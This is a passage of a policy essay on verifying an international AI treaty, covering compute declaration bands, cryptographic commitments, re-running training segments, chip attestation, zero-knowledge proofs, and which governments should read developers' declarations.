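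A rival can narrow the band with other facts. If it knows that the developer used 100,000 H100s for 15 to 20 days, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, the run used between 5.2 and 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the training data at between 43 and 58 trillion tokens. A treaty under which developers report compute in bands therefore has to keep the dates and the number of chips imprecise as well.

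Bands also make false declarations harder to spot. If the developer reports parameters, tokens and compute in bands of this width, its parameter and token bands are consistent with three neighbouring compute bands, which together run from 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could report the compute band below the true one and the figures would still agree. To limit this, the band edges should fall on the treaty's legal limits, and a developer in the band just below a limit should have to show inspectors the exact figure.

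### Records that stay with the developer

Inspectors could read the exact figure at the developer's office, as they read sensitive drawings at chemical and nuclear plants. This needs only a locked room and a computer with no internet connection, and developers already accept similar terms from evaluators.

Letting inspectors read records only at the developer's site protects large files better than small ones. Nobody can memorise 200 billion weights, but an expert could memorise the proportions of a data mixture in a few minutes. The developer could also rewrite a record before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA prevents this by sealing the cabinet that holds the records, but a training log can't stay sealed while the developer is adding to it every day.

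### How a commitment works

A cryptographic commitment makes changes to a digital file detectable, roughly as a seal shows whether a cabinet has been opened. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from the code or to make a different file with the same code.

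A developer could divide a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 10,000 segments. For each segment, it logs the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and settings, and the ending checkpoint. It adds a long random number to each log. Without this number, a rival could guess a short, predictable log and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer then hashes each log and sends the hashes to the treaty body during the run.

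Months later the treaty body picks segment 7,341 at random. The developer opens that log in the locked room and keeps the other 9,999 closed. The inspectors' computer hashes the log and compares the result with the code on file. If the two match, nobody has changed the log since the developer filed the code.

One opening gives little assurance. If the developer had altered 1 percent of the logs after filing, a single random choice would have a 1 percent chance of hitting one of them. With 300 openings the chance of hitting at least one rises to 95 percent, and the inspectors would still have seen only 3 percent of the run. The general formula is:

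chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if one record in a thousand were false, inspectors who opened 3,200 records would have a 96 percent chance of detecting false records. The number they need to open hardly depends on the total, so a larger run doesn't force the developer to reveal more records.

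But a matching hash shows only that the log is consistent with what the developer filed. If the developer invented the log before hashing it, the hashes will still match. Commitments also can't show that the declaration is complete. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do about 21 runs of this size a year, and a developer could file valid hashes for one of them and nothing for the other 20.

Cankaya and colleagues try to close part of this gap by having a device do the hashing rather than the developer. Their proposed device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The treaty body would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter would give the developer a copy of everything the device sends out, so the developer could recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device was not leaking secrets. The developer would keep the original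 traffic and would have to produce any part the treaty body later chose.

A developer could still carry out a secret training run inside the building, but any results sent out by cable would have a hash that the developer might have to explain. The design does not cover undeclared data centres, and someone would have to guard the building to stop results from leaving in other ways. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

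### Re-running part of the training

To find out whether a log is true, someone has to repeat the work it describes. Inspectors would load the starting checkpoint, data and code from segment 7,341 into another cluster, rerun that part of the training and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end of the log.

Each of the 10,000 segments takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about four hours on 1,000 H100s. Inspectors would need about 52 days to repeat 300 of them. If the developer divided the run into 100,000 shorter segments, inspectors could repeat 300 in about five days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, a checkpoint from which training can resume takes up roughly 2.5 terabytes, so 100,000 would need about 250 petabytes.

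The developer and the inspectors both need to trust the checking cluster, which would hold the developer's most valuable files. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the treaty body would supply, secure and operate the chips, so that the developer couldn't rig the result. The developer would control the room around the chips, block radio signals and search people on their way out, so that only the agreed answer could leave.

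In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip in ways almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

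Cankaya therefore proposes at least three small clusters inside the developer's data centre: one trusted by the developer's side, one by the verifying side and one by a third party. All receive the same files and do the same work. They release a verdict only if they agree, and both sides see exactly what is released. This design assumes only that nobody has compromised all the clusters in the same way, so the two sides don't have to find a single perfectly secure chip.

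The paper mostly describes how to check a model's answers to customers. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The treaty body would have to treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap some of its fastest internal connections.

An honest developer can also fail a re-run, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and a repeated segment may not give exactly the same weights. Cankaya points to a system called Verde, which gets identical answers from a language model on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations. Without identical results, inspectors have to accept close ones, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might then pass off a result it never computed. They consider how to test for this an open research problem.

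### What a secure chip can vouch for

Attestation could make much of this re-running unnecessary, because the chip that does the original work also signs a record of it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how this works in the secure areas, or enclaves, of current processors. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs a report that lists the hashes.

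Anyone can compare these hashes with those of the software they expected and check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. The person checking also supplies a new random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

This allows inspectors to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. With further development, a chip could also certify that a model came from particular code and data. Of the technical methods, this would give inspectors the most direct evidence of what the chips had done.

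But everyone has to trust the manufacturer. China would have to believe certificates from Nvidia, and the United States would have to believe those from Huawei. Both would also have to believe that nobody can extract a chip's key, since whoever has it can sign false reports. MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart, notes that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

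The security record of these technologies is mixed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A dishonest developer could use a flaw to forge reports, and a dishonest inspector could use one to reach the weights.

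### The price of a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The developer uses its secret data to calculate a proof that a statement is true, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning anything else about the data. The difficulty is that producing a proof takes a lot of computing.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the part that takes the most computation by proving how well a finished model performs rather than how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then calculates how well the model predicts the text and proves that the result came from the committed weights.

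For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, producing a proof of the operations the experiment covered took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. An H100 at 40 percent efficiency could run that model on the same text in about a thirtieth of a second. If the proof came from a comparable chip, producing it took around 4,000 times as long as the calculation.

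At that rate, proving every step of the 17-day training run would take the same 100,000 chips nearly 190 years. The real time would probably be longer, because Liang and colleagues didn't have to prove the steps that adjust the weights. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model.

The proof also hides less than a developer might want, because the auditor has to know the model's architecture. It doesn't show how much compute the training took, so a treaty body could use it to check that a committed model had a certain ability, but not that its developer had stayed below a limit on compute.

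Faster methods provide less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a record of every intermediate result and then opens a few entries at random, much like the logs in the earlier example. This shows that an answer probably came from the promised model, and it avoids the hundreds of seconds that a full proof can take. But each opened entry reveals a little of the calculation. Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the sealed clusters with zero-knowledge proofs if the proofs become fast enough.

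### Answers can leak too

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and a series of them can reveal a lot. Suppose a treaty body may ask only whether a run used more than a given amount of compute. If it knows the figure lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, it can halve the range (on a logarithmic scale) with each question. After seven questions, it knows the compute to within about 4 percent. A treaty would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

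The choice of test matters as much. An auditor who uses the method of Liang and colleagues could test the model on a page from a book. If the model predicts that page unusually well, the developer probably trained it on the book. The proof would keep the weights secret but still give a copyright owner useful evidence. Developers should therefore have a say in which kinds of test are allowed, but they shouldn't see the actual questions in advance, because they could prepare for them.

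A failed check can expose more of the developer's secrets, because inspectors would then want to see more of the record. Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because someone cheated, because a chip made a random error or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case. If one in 10,000 checks of honest declarations failed (an invented rate) and the treaty body made 3,200 such checks a month, it would have a false alarm about every three months. A treaty needs agreed steps for finding the cause without opening the whole record at the first mismatch.

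A dishonest inspector could also leak information from the sealed room by causing faults on purpose. Each fault can leak one bit, because whether the check fails is a signal. Cankaya would set a maximum number of faults in advance and investigate if the system exceeded it.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues published the fullest assessment in July 2025, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as hardware security, machine learning and international relations. They describe six layers of verification that are meant to be largely independent of each other.

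| Layer | Assessment in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Severe unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Can fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Can fit existing chips, but need new sensors and probably trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
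| Interviews with staff | Simple and already used elsewhere; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Already used elsewhere; hard for other countries to verify |

They conclude that someone could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Each layer would have to establish that declared runs took place as described, that they obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else of importance, and that no large data centre was hidden. A cheat would target whichever was easiest to fake, so an excellent check on declared runs is of limited use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

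These methods are also meant for thousands of chips running for several months. A thousand H100s running for two months perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require reports on runs 200 times smaller, and the technical layers might miss runs of that size.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist in a form reliable enough for governments, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that training complied with the rules. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues) say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Their collaboration is encouraging, but the paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

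Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test on two servers containing 16 H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat it with a test plan that the company can't review in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. The company has allotted 18 months for the project and says the result won't be good enough for a treaty.

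One of its targets is to estimate computing work from electricity use to within 10 percent. That would be useful, but on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 10 percent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all the errors went the same way, two undeclared runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unnoticed.

Lucid Computing also summarises a progress report by Amodo, an engineering company in the same field. Amodo found that the algorithms for re-running work had advanced significantly, but it graded the security of the checking servers, the installation of network taps and physical security "not on track". Nobody had begun to test a re-running system by attacking it. Most of the missing parts would protect developers' secrets, so developers have good reason to want such tests done before a treaty depends on the system.

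Limits on the connections between chips could avoid much of the secrecy problem. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer customers. A treaty could therefore let a data centre serve customers but cap the speed of its internal connections so that large training runs become impractical. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from ordinary use, and Amodo has built a prototype. The treaty body would learn little except that the cap was in place. But better ways of training over slow connections would make the cap less effective, and it would not help with a data centre that is allowed to train.

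### Could inspectors stand in for the technology?

Governments can start checking declarations before any of this is ready. MIRI says inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips, looking for tampering, auditing security and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to give some assurance with little preparation. The chemical and nuclear treaties also began with people and simple instruments, and added better technology later.

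Physical security would be necessary in any case, because without it someone could run a cable around a network tap or enter a sealed cluster unnoticed. Cankaya's system assumes cameras, sensors or guards around the data centre for as long as it operates.

While counting chips, inspectors could learn how the developer connects and cools them, how much spare capacity it has and which new equipment has arrived. An expert would notice more than the developer expected, as Monsanto's engineer did at Luling. Cameras that run continuously would record deliveries and staff movements. The developer could cover some equipment and restrict the inspectors' route, as at centrifuge plants, but inspectors counting the chips would still learn the size of the cluster.

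Most of this information is less valuable than code or weights. Developers risk revealing more when inspectors ask what the chips are doing, because inspectors can't tell by looking at them. Without a trusted technical method, inspectors have to read logs, code and data themselves, question engineers or take the developer's word. People have to read more of the developer's secrets when the technology is less mature.

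A treaty could avoid that choice by keeping the chips switched off, although the developer would then lose its revenue. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that reopening them would depend on verification technology. Inspectors can use seals and an electricity meter to check that a cluster is idle without opening any files, so the developer would keep its secrets.

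Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, which would cost about $3 billion, those limits are about $300 million and $30 million. If the equipment existed and both governments trusted it, a developer facing months of idle chips would probably pay that much to keep working without letting inspectors read its code.

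## Which governments should see a declaration?

Until machines can check a whole declaration, people will have to read parts of it, and a treaty has to settle which governments those people answer to. States trust a treaty more when they can read each other's declarations, but this does more harm to companies, because some of those states have their own developers who could use the trade secrets.

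*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "transparency-security tradeoff" first among the difficulties of checking an AI agreement. The idea comes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on arms control, and Daley (2026) applies it to a possible agreement between the United States and China in *Proving the Negative*. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a training cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency, so an inspector who checks one kind of work learns about the others.

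### Three ways to share

| | All States Parties read it | The treaty body keeps it | Two rivals exchange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA safeguards | US-Russian nuclear treaties |
| Who could cheat | A state that files vague declarations | A state that deceives or controls the treaty body | Both rivals, if they overlook each other's breaches |
| Who could spy | Any member government | The body's staff, and anyone who breaks in | The rival, which receives the data by right |
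| What a small state gets | The same files as a large one | A conclusion | Nothing, unless a rival shares it |

If every government receives the declarations, a state that cheats has to fool all of them, but any of them can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking a declaration in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent with two recipients and 14 percent with 15. With 192, the number of other members in the Chemical Weapons Convention, it is more than 85 percent. Which governments receive the declarations matters as much as how many do. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their governments could profit from a stolen training method only by selling it, while the United States and China have companies that could use it immediately.

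A small state would get the files but might not be able to do much with them. A ministry with one AI specialist can't tell whether a declared figure matches the training code, so the state would probably have to share experts with its neighbours or rely on a friendly power.

If the treaty body keeps the declarations to itself, all governments are formally equal because they receive only the body's conclusions. In practice, the United States and China, unlike most other states, could check those conclusions against their own intelligence. A government that wanted to cheat would have to deceive only the treaty body, and could try to steal its internal documents, as Iran appears to have done with the IAEA's.

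Under their nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia exchanged information directly, without an international body in between. Under New START, the last of these treaties, they exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year. Scher and colleagues point out that under START I, signed in 1991, each side even gave the other nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play the recordings. Each government could punish the other for withholding data by withholding its own. The United States did this after Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the exchange had long stopped when the treaty expired in February 2026.

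Those exchanges did companies little commercial harm, because American and Russian missile makers did not compete for the same customers. Even so, according to Greco, the United States refused to let Soviet inspectors into its missile factories under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and accepted only monitoring at the gates. In AI, the cluster is the equivalent of the missile factory, and American and Chinese developers, unlike the missile makers, sell similar products.

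Washington and Beijing have taken a small step towards direct exchange. At their May 2026 summit, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as vulnerable to concerns such as access and verification. In September, the two governments proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's (2026) *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. An incident alert would reveal much less than a declaration of a training run, but a direct exchange of either would leave out other countries.

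### What the draft treaties provide

Two closely related drafts have opposite rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, governed by a council of the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. Under Article IV, the agency may not share information about a declared training run unless it determines that the run violates the treaty. It must then give all parties enough information to decide for themselves whether there was a violation.

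This is close to the IAEA's approach, but the exception could do harm. Suppose a developer broke the treaty by using an unapproved technique that cuts the compute needed for a model by two thirds. To convince every government, the agency might have to describe the technique, which would spread knowledge the treaty was meant to contain. A government might also accuse a rival mainly to get its files.

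The exception also doesn't help a state that has doubts before the agency reaches a finding. That state can demand an explanation, which the other government must give within five days, and it can ask the council for help. But the council may know little about the run, because the agency's staff hold the declaration.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China. The treaty body must give both governments, unfiltered, all the information it receives or produces, including declarations, chip registers and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believe neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis. Other parties have no such right, although the council can invite selected states to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they need to take part.

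This draft gives the developer's code and data some protection by letting officials examine them at the training site and barring inspectors from taking data away. The treaty body might then have only notes to pass on. But American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve every monitored run, which requires checking that the code uses only permitted techniques. An engineer working for the Chinese government would therefore read an American developer's code, and one working for the US government would read a Chinese developer's.

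The rules on checkpoints are hard to reconcile. The treaty body can demand a checkpoint and must pass on everything it receives, but under another article no party gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to state that the duty to share information does not include weights.

The two drafts also differ on challenge inspections of suspected sites. The book's draft requires a majority of the council, so eight of the 15 members could order an inspection in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues require consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A state that can't force an inspection has more need to read its rival's declarations.

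The second draft would put middle-sized AI powers at a disadvantage. If the French developer Mistral trained a model large enough to need monitoring, its declaration would go to the US and Chinese governments, but France would have no right to see the declarations of Mistral's American and Chinese competitors. France and Britain objected to a similar inequality in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. Greco reports that they rejected monitoring of weapons production because it would have covered their factories but not those in North America or the Soviet Union east of the Urals.

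MIRI has kept the draft's basic structure. The conference version by Scher and colleagues still centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, and MIRI's May 2026 summary still describes fifteen articles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a less drastic proposal, which would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Most of these institutes belong to governments, so officials would still read the developers' secrets, but they would be technical specialists instead of diplomats or intelligence officers. The risk to American companies' secrets would depend largely on whether China's institute could audit them.

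### Does secrecy weaken confidence?

If only the treaty body sees the evidence, nobody else can correct its mistakes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers' own reports do not replace external verification. The same reasoning applies to a treaty body whose work no outsider can check, particularly if two powerful members appoint and can dismiss its director.

Other governments may also know things that inspectors don't. Suppose a state declares 100,000 advanced chips, but a supplier country has records of exporting 160,000 to it. The supplier would notice the gap if it could read the declaration. But the treaty body could ask the supplier for its export records and compare the numbers itself, without revealing the declared one. This works for any check that a government can make with its own records, but not for one that depends on an official noticing something unexpected.

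Greco's 1991 warning about too much secrecy was a response to the IAEA's record. By then the main worry was whether the agency could give early and up-to-date information about the spread of nuclear weapons. Iraq's declarations left out its secret nuclear programme, so circulating them more widely would not have revealed it. Iraq's case is therefore a better argument for telling governments promptly about doubts and unanswered questions than for showing them companies' files.

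Another argument for openness is that rivals already know most of what a declaration would contain. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand the general technical measures well, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. This is plausible for broad relationships, such as how much a model improves with more compute, but much less so for one company's data recipe or the start date of its next training run.

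The main argument for narrower sharing is that a rival government may pass what it reads to its own companies. It could promise not to, but outsiders couldn't check. Supporters of wider sharing can reply that such a government spies anyway and would have to reveal its own companies' methods in return. Both points are true, but a declaration is more reliable than stolen fragments, and the exchange is unequal if one side is ahead. A developer with a six-month lead would reveal six months of progress and might learn little.

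A country with a large lead might then refuse to join. Daley observes that advance warning of training runs appeals to states that want to avoid surprises, but a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival. A treaty with weaker access rights that both countries join may allow more verification than a stricter one that the leader stays out of.

Sharing declarations with fewer governments also limits the spread of dangerous methods, whoever owns them. A state with a large cluster could use a leaked method to train a model that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and nobody could undo that. Critics usually reply that most methods become known within a year anyway, but the state could train the model during that year.

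Wider access might not increase confidence. Daley describes a cycle in which a state fears spying and provides less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state becomes more afraid. Better AI makes this worse, because a government can store a harmless-looking declaration and analyse it years later with stronger tools. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. This safeguard works much better when a treaty body keeps the files than when governments circulate them, because a treaty body could open its access records for such a check and a foreign intelligence service would not.

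### Four hard cases

Some governments own an AI developer or depend on one for military work, which is a reason to keep sensitive data from them. But ownership is a poor test, because a government can also help a favoured company with contracts, loans or cheap electricity. By that standard, both the United States and China favour national developers. The treaty could let only readers from countries without a frontier developer see the most valuable fields. Those readers would have less use for the secrets, but a rival could still bribe them, and few of them may have trained a frontier model.

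A developer may also split one run among several countries. Both drafts set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so three clusters could each perform 4 × 10²³ FLOP and appear legal, although the whole run would use 1.2 × 10²⁴. Only a reader with all three declarations could calculate the total. The developer's home state could file the full declaration, while each host state reported only the chips and computing time used on its territory, with a shared number identifying the run. The treaty body would see the total, and the hosts would not have to learn anything about the model's design. A host government could still demand more information from the data centre under its own laws, so the treaty would have to forbid states from using declarations as a pretext for such demands.

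A developer may fear its own government reading its declaration. The treaty's secrecy rules mainly restrict the treaty body and foreign states, so a defence ministry might use data from its National Authority to copy a method or choose a model for military use. The ministry could often get the same data under other national powers, which the treaty can't remove, but the treaty need not create a convenient collection for it to search. The developer could encrypt the sensitive part of its declaration so that only the treaty body could open it, and the National Authority would forward the file unread. However, the state would then be responsible for the accuracy of a document it hadn't checked.

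Finally, a state might classify a declaration to hide a breach. States classify so much under the chemical treaty that a secrecy mark alone would not look suspicious. According to Greco, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a state keep inspectors away from "sensitive points", but the state had to declare whether those points held any weapons that the treaty limited. An AI treaty could similarly let a state restrict who reads a field, but always require it to state whether the run was within the limits and allow the treaty body to check.

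The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at data centres that matter to national security. These sites would be obvious places to cheat. A cluster of only 1,000 H100s at 40 percent efficiency performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors can't enter, the automated monitoring has to be good enough to detect a training run within days.

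### Who should read which field?

Greco describes an early plan for the chemical treaty that sorted information by who could read it: the public, all States Parties, the treaty body's staff, or inspectors at the plant. The final rules instead sort it by how much harm a leak would do. The early plan suits AI better because the fields in a declaration differ so much in value.

| Reader | What it could see |
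|---|---|
| The public | Developer's name, date of the run and the treaty body's decision, six months after the run ends; exact compute after two or three years |
| All States Parties | Compute band, whether the run was within the limits, unresolved doubts, and a hash of the full declaration |
| The treaty body | Exact compute, planned dates and the chip register |
| Inspectors at the developer's site | Parameter count, amount of data, data recipe, training code and checkpoints |
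| A review panel, if a state disputes a finding | Whatever it needs to settle the dispute, read at the developer's site |

Other governments would learn roughly how large a run was and that inspectors had found it legal, but not its planned dates or how the developer chose its data. Shih and colleagues recommend turning the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that others can check. Every government can see a claim that a run stayed below a limit without seeing the figure behind it.

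The hash would let all governments confirm later that neither the developer nor the treaty body had altered the declaration. This fits the Chinese researcher Dong's view, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, that records of AI systems' actions need not stay with the developer alone.

The panel would keep the treaty body from being the final judge of its own work. It could consist mainly of experts from countries without a frontier developer, plus one from each side of the dispute. A state that wanted a review would have to describe a specific suspicion, and the panel would publish its conclusion but not the method behind it. Withholding the method would avoid the worst consequence of the book's draft, in which proof of a violation could spread a dangerous technique to every party. The panel would have to work quickly, because its finding would come too late to prevent much if someone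 had already copied the model.

The United States and China might reject this scheme and insist on reading each other's files. They could then make a separate agreement covering only their own developers, so that neither would receive French or British declarations. Alternatively, as Daley suggests, the two countries could jointly govern a technical secretariat that receives only narrowly specified records. Smaller states would probably object to both arrangements, because they would have to trust two governments that might prefer to overlook each other's breaches.

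Governments also disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable, and better technology can't resolve that disagreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley notes, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and more inspections also meant more chances to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.
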